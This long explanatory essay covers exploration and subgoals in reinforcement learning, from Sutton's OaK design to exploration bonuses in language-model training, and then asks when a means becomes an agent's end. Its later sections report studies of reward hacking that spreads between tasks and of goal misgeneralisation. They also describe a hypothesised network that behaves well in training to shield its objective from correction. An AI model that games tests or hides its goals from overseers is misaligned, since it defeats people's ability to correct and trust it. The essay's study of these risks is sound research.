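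The subtask was to reach the hallway. The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn models of its four actions and of an option that solved the subtask. It then planned with these models. With a bonus weight of 1, the option took the agent around the penalties, and planning with the option was much faster than planning with single actions alone.

For comparison, the researchers also gave the planner an option that took the shortest path to the hallway, straight through the penalties. Planning still found the best policy, but took longer than with no option. One possible reason is that the planner had five possibilities to check for each state instead of four. Another is that a path through the penalties is rarely part of a good route.

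They then varied the bonus weight:

| Bonus weight | What the option did | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | avoided the penalties; in the second room, headed more for the goal than for the hallway | fastest at first, slow to finish |
| 1 | avoided the penalties | much faster than with actions alone |
| 10 | behaved partly like weight 1 and partly like weight 100 | kept much of the advantage |
| 100 | took the shortest path through the penalties | as slow as with the shortest-path option |

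At a weight of 100, the option takes a penalised route even though its subtask still counts every penalty. Suppose the parcel robot can reach its charger by a quiet road in 12 steps or by a muddy short cut in six, with a one-point penalty on the second, third and fourth steps of the short cut. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a stopping value of 10, the quiet road is worth about 8.95 and the short cut about 6.57. With a stopping value of 100, the short cut is better, by 92.2 to 89.5. Arriving six steps sooner saves about 5.6% of the stopping value, which outweighs the penalties once the stopping value is above about 53.

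Subtasks can therefore respect the reward to different degrees. Choosing a weight that the feature has actually had for the main task gives the designer some protection, because it ties the bonus to the scale of the primary reward. But if the agent once badly overestimated the charger's importance, the bonus could be based on that overestimate.

### Four rooms and four kinds of option

The second test used four rooms, four hallways and another area of penalties. Moves were unreliable, going in the intended direction two thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one ninth of the time. The agent learned one reward-respecting option for each hallway, with a bonus weight of 1. The researchers compared these options with three other kinds:

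- *Shortest-path options* led to the same four hallways and ignored the penalties.
- *Eigenoptions* came from the way the squares connect to one another, and also ignored the reward.
- *Option-critic* options came from a method that has no subtasks and adjusts all its options together to earn more primary reward.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with single actions alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, but later overtook it and ended slightly ahead of every other method. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final difference may mean little, because they measured the agent's own estimate of its return, and for many of the methods that estimate ended slightly above the highest return possible. Still, options helped the agent find a good plan sooner, but did not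 improve the final plan.

Option-critic did poorly even though it respects the reward. Its agent reliably reached the goal but learned only from the squares it normally visited, so its options behaved almost at random in much of the grid. The method also rarely produced four distinct, useful options, because nothing gave each option a different place to stop. The stopping bonus does this, so it matters as much as respecting the reward.

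These tests are small, and the designers chose the hallways, so they did not test whether an agent could discover for itself that a hallway is a useful concept. Sutton and Machado's group describe building subtasks around features as perhaps the newest and "most unproved" of their ideas.

### What keeps the primary reward in charge

In this design, each subtask has its own value function and policy. The stopping bonus affects only these, not the main value function. Off-policy learning lets the robot improve its route to the charger from steps it took while delivering parcels, so it can learn an option without executing it.

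An option can influence the main policy through planning, where it has to compete. The planner updates its estimate of each state's value by

V(s) ← max [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′|s, o)V(s′)]

The maximum is over all options o available in state s, including single actions. The term r(s, o) is the discounted primary reward that the option collects, and p(s′|s, o) is the probability that it will stop in state s′, discounted by the time it takes. The formula does not include the stopping bonus.

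Suppose the robot has learned the muddy short cut because its subtask had a stopping value of 100, while being at the charger is worth only 1 in the main task. The planner values the short cut at −2.94 + 0.94 = −2 and the quiet road at 0.89, so it chooses the quiet road, even though the short cut was the better solution to the subtask. The badly chosen bonus has wasted some learning time, but the robot still avoids the mud.

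The same holds for the junction with the screen, where the task is worth 10. An agent could learn "watch the screen" as an option whose subtask assigns the pictures any value the designer chooses. The planner would value watching once at 0.9 × 10 = 9, less than the 10 for going straight to the task, so the agent would go straight there, whereas a large enough exploration bonus kept it at the screen.

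This protection depends on accurate models. If the robot's model of the short cut leaves out the mud, the planner will choose the short cut. Adding options can make such mistakes more common, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Sutton and colleagues suspect that this effect explains the impossibly high estimates in the four-room test. The planner also does not correct a faulty primary reward, and a large collection of skills would help the robot exploit it.

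### What the subtasks still compete for

Subtasks don't compete for reward in this design, but they do compete for the agent's behaviour, its memory and its thinking time.

Off-policy learning can only use experience that the agent has. If the delivery round never passes a gate, the robot learns nothing about opening gates, however many gate subtasks it has set itself. In the two-room test, the agent got its experience by wandering randomly, and nobody counted the penalties it collected. A working robot would have to give up some deliveries to practise. The Alberta Plan has a step called "Search control and exploration", but its description covers only the order in which the planner should update states, not when the agent should leave its main policy to try something new.

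The agent also has room for only a limited number of features. The Alberta Plan treats this as a central problem, since the agent has to decide which old feature to discard before it can gather data on a new one. Discarding a feature too early may lose a concept that was about to become useful, while keeping it too long takes room from better ones and can preserve a subgoal that is no longer useful. Learning something new can also damage earlier learning in a shared network, and Sutton complains in Patel's 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, that it often does so catastrophically.

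Planning time grows with the number of options. With four actions and one option, the planner checks five possibilities per state. With 100 options, it would check 104, or 26 times as many as with actions alone. Each option therefore has to save more planning than it adds. The shortest-path option in the two-room test didn't, so the planner would have done better without it. The Alberta Plan runs planning in the background so that a slow planner doesn't delay the robot's reactions, but a robot with too many options would still be slow to change its plans.

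### Sutton puts some curiosity back

OaK could in principle work with a reward that contains no curiosity. *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, predicts that knowledge will arise in the service of an ordinary reward. When Dwarkesh Patel asked what reward a general, continually learning agent should have, Sutton said that the reward function is arbitrary, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel, and that for animals in general it is about pleasure and pain. But he added that there should also be a component for "your increasing understanding of your environment", which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

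This moves part of curiosity from the subtasks back into the reward. He did not say how to measure understanding or how much weight to give it. Learning progress is the closest of the usual intrinsic rewards, and it fades when there is nothing left to learn.

However, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. On this view, an agent never runs out of things to learn, so a reward for growing understanding might never fade. Suppose exploring the town keeps earning the robot an intrinsic reward of 0.3 per step, while deliveries earn it 0.2 points per step and it learns nothing from them. If the weight on understanding is above two thirds, the robot does best by exploring forever.

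A reward for understanding could still be useful, because the subtasks give an OaK agent something to learn from its experience but don't make it seek that experience out. Such a reward would make the robot go to the gate to practise. The drawback is that practice would then be one of the things the robot ultimately works for.

Sutton does not think reward has to drive all learning. He told Patel that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. The robot can therefore learn what a gate does without any reward for doing so, provided something has brought it to the gate.

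### What nobody has built yet

No one has yet built the full OaK cycle at a large scale. In the MIT lecture that The Tech reported, Sutton said this was mainly because the field lacks reliable *continual learning*, in which a network keeps learning without forgetting what it knows or losing its ability to learn. The cycle also needs a good way to generate new features from old ones, which is its first step.

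The middle steps are better developed. Sutton, Machado and colleagues demonstrated subtasks, options, models and planning, but one after another, in small grids and with features they supplied. In OaK, all of these would run at once and depend on one another, so an error in a feature would affect its subtask, option and model. They left the last step, in which the agent judges what has been useful and replaces the rest, to future work. This step needs a way to tell which models helped, which they expected to come partly from not-yet-invented methods for directing the planner.

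Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026 to work on these problems. They describe their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by partners at the venture capital firm. Continual learning comes first, and they hope to have much better methods within a couple of years. They want to combine two ideas:

- Each weight in the network would have its own step size, which controls how far a new example can move it. The agent would learn these step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so that a new example changed only the weights that needed to change.
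- The network would keep adding new units with random weights and testing whether they help. Sutton's group already has such an algorithm, *continual backprop*. It extends backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, which normally uses random weights only at the start.

Javed says a designer couldn't simply apply these methods to a finished language model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. After continual learning, they plan to work on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, and on models and planning that use those abstractions.

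DeepMind's MuZero learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them. Sutton therefore went too far when he said, in the same interview, that the field has no examples of an agent that does this, though he allowed that there was probably an odd exception. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is more accurate. MuZero planned one move at a time and had nothing like an option for reaching a hallway.

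BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. This makes the design harder, because a robot with no store of past experience has to update every relevant subtask as events happen, whereas Never Give Up lets all its policies learn from a shared store. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use. Javed accepts that this is impossible with current memory technology, but thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

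### Would subgoals emerge without a design?

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs this many mechanisms. Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, who hosts the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, recorded several of them just after Sutton's 2025 talk. Jake Beck thought the talk conflicted with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Beck thought that OaK imposes a lot of structure by hand, whereas an agent with a memory, trained on many tasks, could learn for itself how to plan and how to learn. He said that large language models already learn this way within a single context.

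Alex Goldie didn't dispute that an intelligent agent may need models and skills, but agreed that these would emerge from enough data and a sufficiently expressive system if the task required them. On this view, designers should make sure that a system can develop these abilities and leave the rest to training.

Sutton has a partial answer. The essay warns mainly against building in knowledge of a particular domain, such as chess strategy or how to detect edges in an image. OaK contains no knowledge of chess, streets or gates, only a procedure for forming concepts and skills. But that procedure is also a human idea about how minds work, and training might produce a better one. Another researcher in Chauhan's recording recalled Sutton saying that he didn't mind people building in such assumptions, as long as they weren't proud of it.

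Beck also pointed to a tension in Sutton's position. An agent that learns how to learn usually does so in a long training phase before anyone uses it, but Sutton wants the agent to learn while it is in use. The agent would then have to use a single stream of experience both to discover a good way of learning and to earn reward.

The experiments on learned exploration support both sides. Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to explore from reward alone, but many of Norman and Clune's reward-maximising agents did not, because they were too unskilled at first to benefit from exploring. Subgoals could fail to emerge for the same reason. Learning to open a gate brings more reward only if the robot can also plan a route through it, so a robot that can't yet plan gains nothing from practising. OaK avoids this problem by having the agent learn the skill before it knows whether the skill will be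 useful.

The choice also affects how easily the robot's owner can inspect its subgoals. An OaK robot would keep an explicit list of its subtasks, each with a bonus weight and a record of how often planning had used it. The owner could look for a subtask with an unusually large bonus weight, although a feature invented by the network may not be one a person would recognise. If the subgoals had instead emerged in training, they would be spread through the network's weights, and the owner would have no list to check.

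## Does rewarding exploration help language models, and does it change what they pursue?

Large language models are the main evidence that useful abilities can emerge from training without a design like OaK. They gain most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers then improve the models' reasoning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. The primary reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Exploration matters because this training can only reinforce solutions the model has tried.

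### How practice narrows a model

In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

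This training also favours whatever the model already does most. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which can be solved with the quadratic formula or by factoring. Suppose a model solves it with the formula in 60% of its attempts, by factoring in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. Both methods earn the same reward, but the formula appears six times as often, so training reinforces it six times as often. The model then uses the formula even more, and may eventually stop factoring.

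Researchers measure this narrowing partly by *entropy*, which shows how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. A severe fall is known as *entropy collapse*. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when the collapse was more severe, models' confidence also matched their accuracy less well.

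Entropy doesn't show whether two answers use different ideas. Two solutions can word the quadratic formula differently and still fail for the same reason. Another measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 79%.

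Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model at first solves each of two questions in 30% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. After training, it solves one question in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@16 drops to about 50%.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar loss even on the training questions. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, and counted the questions that each had solved at least once. Each model solved questions faster at first than its untrained version, but eventually had solved fewer in the same number of attempts. Its answers became less varied even on questions it had never solved. A model gets no useful signal from such questions, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved ones.

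### Paying for unusual answers

Song and colleagues used a version of the visit-count bonus, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given the same final answer to the same question. Counting is practical because the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably help on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models to repeat answers that had already been marked wrong.

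A version that subtracts a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and is penalised after that. With the harder of the two main training sets, the best pass@1 on competition maths during training rose from 21.8% to 24.3% for the Llama model and from 40.3% to 41.9% for the Qwen model. The weight on the bonus stayed fixed, but the bonus for each answer shrank as that answer was repeated.

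The narrowing continued more slowly with the bonus. The Llama model's pass@32 fell from a best of 47.4% to 36.2% by the end of training without the bonus, and from 44.8% to 39.3% with it.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward the model for answers that it finds surprising itself. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is a quarter, a surprising correct answer can earn 1.25, but a surprising wrong one still earns at most −0.75. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, whereas with the bonus it stayed more confident in the right ones.

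With this bonus, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for GRPO alone. The improvement depended on reducing the bonus during training. A constant bonus gave 48.2%, the same as GRPO alone, a steadily reduced one gave 48.7%, and a strong one that ended abruptly gave 50.6%.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) measure novelty from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while it writes. An answer gets a larger reward if its hidden states differ from those of the other answers in its group. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. The model was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as one trained with plain GRPO was in 256. The novelty measure resets with each batch, so it does not fade as training continues.

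Hu and colleagues keep the total reward unchanged but redistribute the credit. A larger language model groups the answers by strategy, and the algorithm divides each answer's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of answers in its group and α sets the strength of the adjustment. When α is 1, six solutions that use the formula together get as much credit as one that uses factoring, which cancels the formula's six-to-one lead in the earlier example. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, averaging pass@k over budgets of up to 64 attempts. The model scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.160 after training with their method.

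### When the bonus does harm

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, warns that a language model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. This is a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise itself. *ExTra* (2026) and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) therefore give the exploration bonus only to correct answers. The second paper also limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum task reward.

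An exploration bonus can hurt performance even when it is given only for correct answers. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added such a bonus, based on random network distillation (RND), to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that already includes measures against entropy collapse. Accuracy fell slightly in all three models they tested.

They then gave the bonus to a separate copy of the model, the explorer. They kept only its solutions that were correct, finished within a length limit and were not repetitive, and chose the shortest for each problem. They trained a second copy, the student, to imitate these solutions, and then trained it with a reward for correctness alone. They repeated this for four rounds, lowering the weight of the bonus from 0.75 to 0.25. The table shows average pass@1 on five maths benchmarks.

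| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with bonus | Student with separate explorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |

The smallest model would have reached only 47.3% with four times as much ordinary training. The model people will use never receives the novelty reward, as with the separate policies in Never Give Up. The imitation step alone did not explain the improvement. In a single-round test on AIME 2024, imitation without further training on correctness scored 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%, while the full method scored 52.8%.

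Rewarding exploration also adds little if a model already tries many approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for an agent that answers questions by retrieving documents. The original model already used 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem. In training, the agent earned an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in its batch had retrieved. It learned to solve four new problems but lost the ability to solve three others, a smaller net gain than from training on the task reward alone.

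The size of a bonus can also be hard to control. *Venture* (2026) trains robots to follow language instructions and deliberately keeps the novelty reward after a robot has learned its task. It sets the weight so that the average novelty reward per attempt equals a tenth of the reward for one success. When the robot's experience was replayed as a check, the novelty reward soon fell to about a twentieth. If the running averages used to measure novelty had started from standard default values, the novelty reward would have been worth more than two successes, enough to make seeking novelty more rewarding than completing the task.

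Developers can also encourage variety without rewarding novelty. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training that rewards a group of answers if any of them is correct. Suppose a problem has two possible methods, only one of which works, and the model can't tell which. Trying the same method twice succeeds half the time, while trying each once always succeeds. Both average one correct answer, so rewarding each correct answer separately wouldn't favor variety, but the group reward does. Variety is then a means to task reward, like exploration for the agent with two levers.

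### Models that set their own tasks

Curiosity can also influence which problems a model practises on. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model acts as a proposer, which writes programming puzzles, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, it may have to find an input that makes a given program produce a given output.

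The system runs each program in Python to find the correct answer. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
- reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver makes eight attempts at a puzzle, the proposer earns 0.875 when one is correct, 0.125 when seven are correct, and nothing when all or none are. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for puzzles that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses incur a separate penalty in both roles.

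Training started from a single example program, which returned its input. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on standard maths and coding tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6%. Most of the improvement was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though every puzzle was about programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to about 13 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on maths problems. Before this training, all of these models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

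It is unclear what the primary reward is in this arrangement. The model maximises

proposer's reward + λ × solver's reward

where λ sets the balance between the two. The solver's reward is the closest to a primary reward, because running the program settles whether an answer is right. But the model also chooses the questions. The maths and coding tests that interest the designers never enter the reward, so the model improves at them only if its own puzzles happen to teach something useful.

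The proposer's reward acts as curiosity and resembles learning progress, but it measures current difficulty instead of improvement, so it is still vulnerable to a version of the noisy television problem. For example, the proposer could write a program whose yes-or-no answer depends on a calculation too long for the solver to carry out. The program gives the same output every time, so it passes the check, and a solver that guesses is right about half the time. The proposer could keep earning 0.5 for such puzzles although the solver learns nothing from them. An OaK agent would eventually drop a subtask that did not help it plan for its primary reward, but Absolute Zero has no outside task to judge its puzzles against.

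Later systems change how the tasks arise. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one role writes requests that the other will answer badly, so one gains what the other loses. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discourages meaningless requests. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two untrained networks. One writes programs for a simple general-purpose computer, and the other predicts their output. Neither trains on natural data, but the second network gets steadily better at predicting it as the two receive more computing power. Unlike Absolute Zero, this system has no head start from human text, though Cowsik and colleagues present it as an early proof of concept.

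### Changes outside the task

There is little evidence on whether training a language model to explore changes its later goals. The experiments above mainly measured accuracy and variety, which do not show what a model would pursue once the exploration bonus was removed. Training to explore could plausibly affect behavior elsewhere, since other training effects have spread. Models whose answers became less varied on questions they had solved also gave less varied answers on unsolved ones, and models that learned to exploit a faulty reward have sometimes misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

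The closest measurements come from Punjwani and Goldblum, who tested general knowledge, logic and the ability to follow instructions as well as maths. Models that trained directly with the novelty bonus improved at maths but got worse on the other tests. The students that learned from separate explorers avoided this loss. Punjwani and Goldblum call the declines modest and suggest they happened because the reward checks only maths, so nothing in training corrects damage to other abilities. They also found that the bonus tended to make the explorers' written reasoning support their final answers less well, though the effect was mild by the last round. That could make a model harder to supervise, but neither result shows that the models had come to value novelty.

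Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They took this as a reason to work on safer training. Such examples can't show whether the tasks the model set itself caused the problem, or whether the model would have acted on what it wrote.

For a direct test, researchers could train two copies of a model to the same accuracy, giving one a novelty bonus that later faded to zero, and then give both ordinary work in which unusual methods earned nothing. If the copy trained with the bonus used odd methods more often, it might only have kept a habit from training. If it repeatedly gave up task reward to reach something unfamiliar, even when the usual route was blocked and it had to find another, that would be much stronger evidence that novelty had become one of its goals.

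## When does a means become an end for the agent?

People sometimes go on wanting a thing after their reason for wanting it has gone. The American psychologist Allport, in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), called this *functional autonomy*, meaning that a motive grows out of an older one and then no longer depends on it. He gives the example of a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Similarly, a miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding when rich, and a good workman can't do a careless job even when careless work pays better.

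Something similar could happen to the parcel robot. In training it learns to visit its charger, because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. Its owner then fits a battery that never runs down. If the robot still goes out of its way to reach the charger, visiting the charger has changed from a means into something like an end.

Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when full. Other rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning an easier one. These results show that habits persist, but they don't show that the rats had come to want the long path. A rat that climbed over an obstacle to reach the long path would be better evidence.

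The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea that a means can become an end. If it were true, he argued, people would feel a growing urge to walk or get dressed as they got better at it, and they don't. Allport replied that a skill is its own motive only while it is unfinished. A child learning to dress enjoys it for its own sake, but an adult gets dressed for other reasons. Nobody finishes art or science, so an interest in them can last a lifetime. Allport's account is close to a reward for learning progress, which fades once the learner has mastered something. If the same holds for machines, a routine trip to the charger is less likely to become an end than exploring a town too large to know completely.

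### What reward does to a network

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent does not necessarily aim for reward. His argument covers methods, such as GRPO, that adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it. If the robot later learns what the button does and can press it itself, Turner sees no strong reason to expect that it will, because its training has never strengthened an interest in the button.

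Some learning methods have been proven to eventually reach the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every source of reward. If a sufficiently rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, a person who learned this way would inevitably find it and become addicted. Real agents can't try everything, partly because some actions would destroy them.

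On this account, a means could easily become an end. When the parcel robot charges its battery and then delivers a parcel, the reward can strengthen its tendency to seek both chargers and customers, with neither marked as a means.

One critic replied that training would still tend to produce reward-seekers once agents understand the world well. If the person with the button sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will score higher than one that tries to clear up rubbish, so training should gradually favour the reward-seeker. Another reader answered that doing the task usually earns reward early in training, so the agent might come to want either one, or both. If it wants to do the task by the time it understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change this. The order in which an agent learns things could therefore affect what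 it ends up valuing.

Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly and use no world model. An agent that learns to predict reward and then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward is much closer to a reward maximiser. Other readers thought the dispute was partly about words, because "the agent's goal" can mean either what the training algorithm maximises or what the trained policy pursues.

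### An optimiser inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a related argument in 2019. Training searches for a network that earns a high reward, and that network may itself search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the best. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the standard it uses to judge plans its *mesa-objective*. Training selects networks by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour, such as reaching customers and reaching porch lights in a town where every customer has one.

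Turner's argument doesn't require an agent with a single objective. The robot could have tendencies that particular situations trigger, such as turning towards a charger when it sees one. With its new battery, that robot might waste a few minutes whenever it passed a charger. A mesa-optimiser that valued charging would plan its whole day around charging, and would look for another route if someone closed the road.

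Hubinger and colleagues also described a case in which training could not easily correct the objective. A network that understands it is in training may behave as its designers want so that training does not change its objective. Once it no longer expects correction, it could pursue that objective openly.

### Coins and keys

The first experiments on such failures used simple video games and concerned *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, in which the reward fails to capture what the designer wants. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct.

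In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

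Another of their games is closer to the charger example. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and it gets a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has 4 keys and 8 chests. Keys are scarce, so an agent gets the highest possible total reward, 4, by collecting all of them and then opening chests. In a test maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, four of the keys are useless. The trained agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys gained it nothing and delayed its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of opening a chest from 1 to about 0.82.

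Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognise or comes up more often than the real one. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a substitute. Treating a means as an end can therefore help an agent in the environment where it learned to do so.

The keys experiment doesn't show that the agent had a mesa-objective. A simple rule such as "go to the nearest key" could produce the same behaviour without any search. In an online discussion of a similar proposed experiment, one participant suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that is best at collecting keys and one that is best at opening chests. The comparison would show more precisely which goal the agent's behaviour fits, but not whether the agent plans.

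More varied training often prevented the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know what to vary. The original CoinRun levels differed in many ways, but not in the position of the coin.

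Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that rare exceptions in training may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, the best possible return is 1, and the cheese is in the top corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of the other mazes, so it loses at most 0.01 on average across all of them. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the mouse may never find it.

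One remedy for learning the wrong goal uses *regret*, the difference between the highest return an agent could have got and the return it got. An opponent picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. A mouse that only goes to the corner soon faces mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of the minimum, the mouse will do almost as well as possible in every maze the opponent could have chosen. In practice the opponent is imperfect, and some agents trained this way still learned the wrong goal, though less often than with ordinary training. The reward must also be correct in the unusual mazes.

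### Cheating that spreads between tasks

Language models provide a different test because they can learn a trick in one task and carry it into others. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. In coding tasks, designers want working programs but reward a model for passing tests. A model that writes code only to pass the tests is still following its reward, so the trick has not outlived its purpose. The behavior is more relevant here if the model also cheats in tasks where cheating never earned it reward.

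In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set of coding tasks and on short text tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, such as writing a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful".

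The researchers had first trained other copies of the model to follow written principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat in coding, but they cheated less than the ordinary model on the text tasks. The earlier training therefore kept some of its effect in tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating learned on a small testbed carried over to standard coding problems. The models cheated less on the harder of two benchmarks, probably because cheating was also harder there.

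There is less agreement about whether learning to cheat changes a model's wider goals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that had learned to cheat scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour, the same as models that had not. The researchers then tested for subtler effects using three tests of deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny, in which models that learned to hack became misaligned more broadly, even after training on documents that presented hacking as acceptable.

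These studies are good evidence that a habit can spread to similar tasks. They are weaker evidence that passing tests had become a goal, since none of the results above shows a model giving up something else it valued in order to pass a test.

### Three states and a small mistake

The reward itself can also include a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can make the worst possible policy look best.

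Their example has three states, which a version of the parcel robot can illustrate:

- In the *common state*, the robot waits for an order and gets a reward of 0.
- At the *instrumental goal*, it stands at a customer's gate and pays a parking fee, for a reward of −1.
- At the *terminal goal*, it delivers the parcel and gets a reward of M.

The robot can choose to move or stay. Staying in the common state or at the gate keeps it there. Moving from the common state takes it to the gate with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the gate always leads to the delivery, after which the robot always returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

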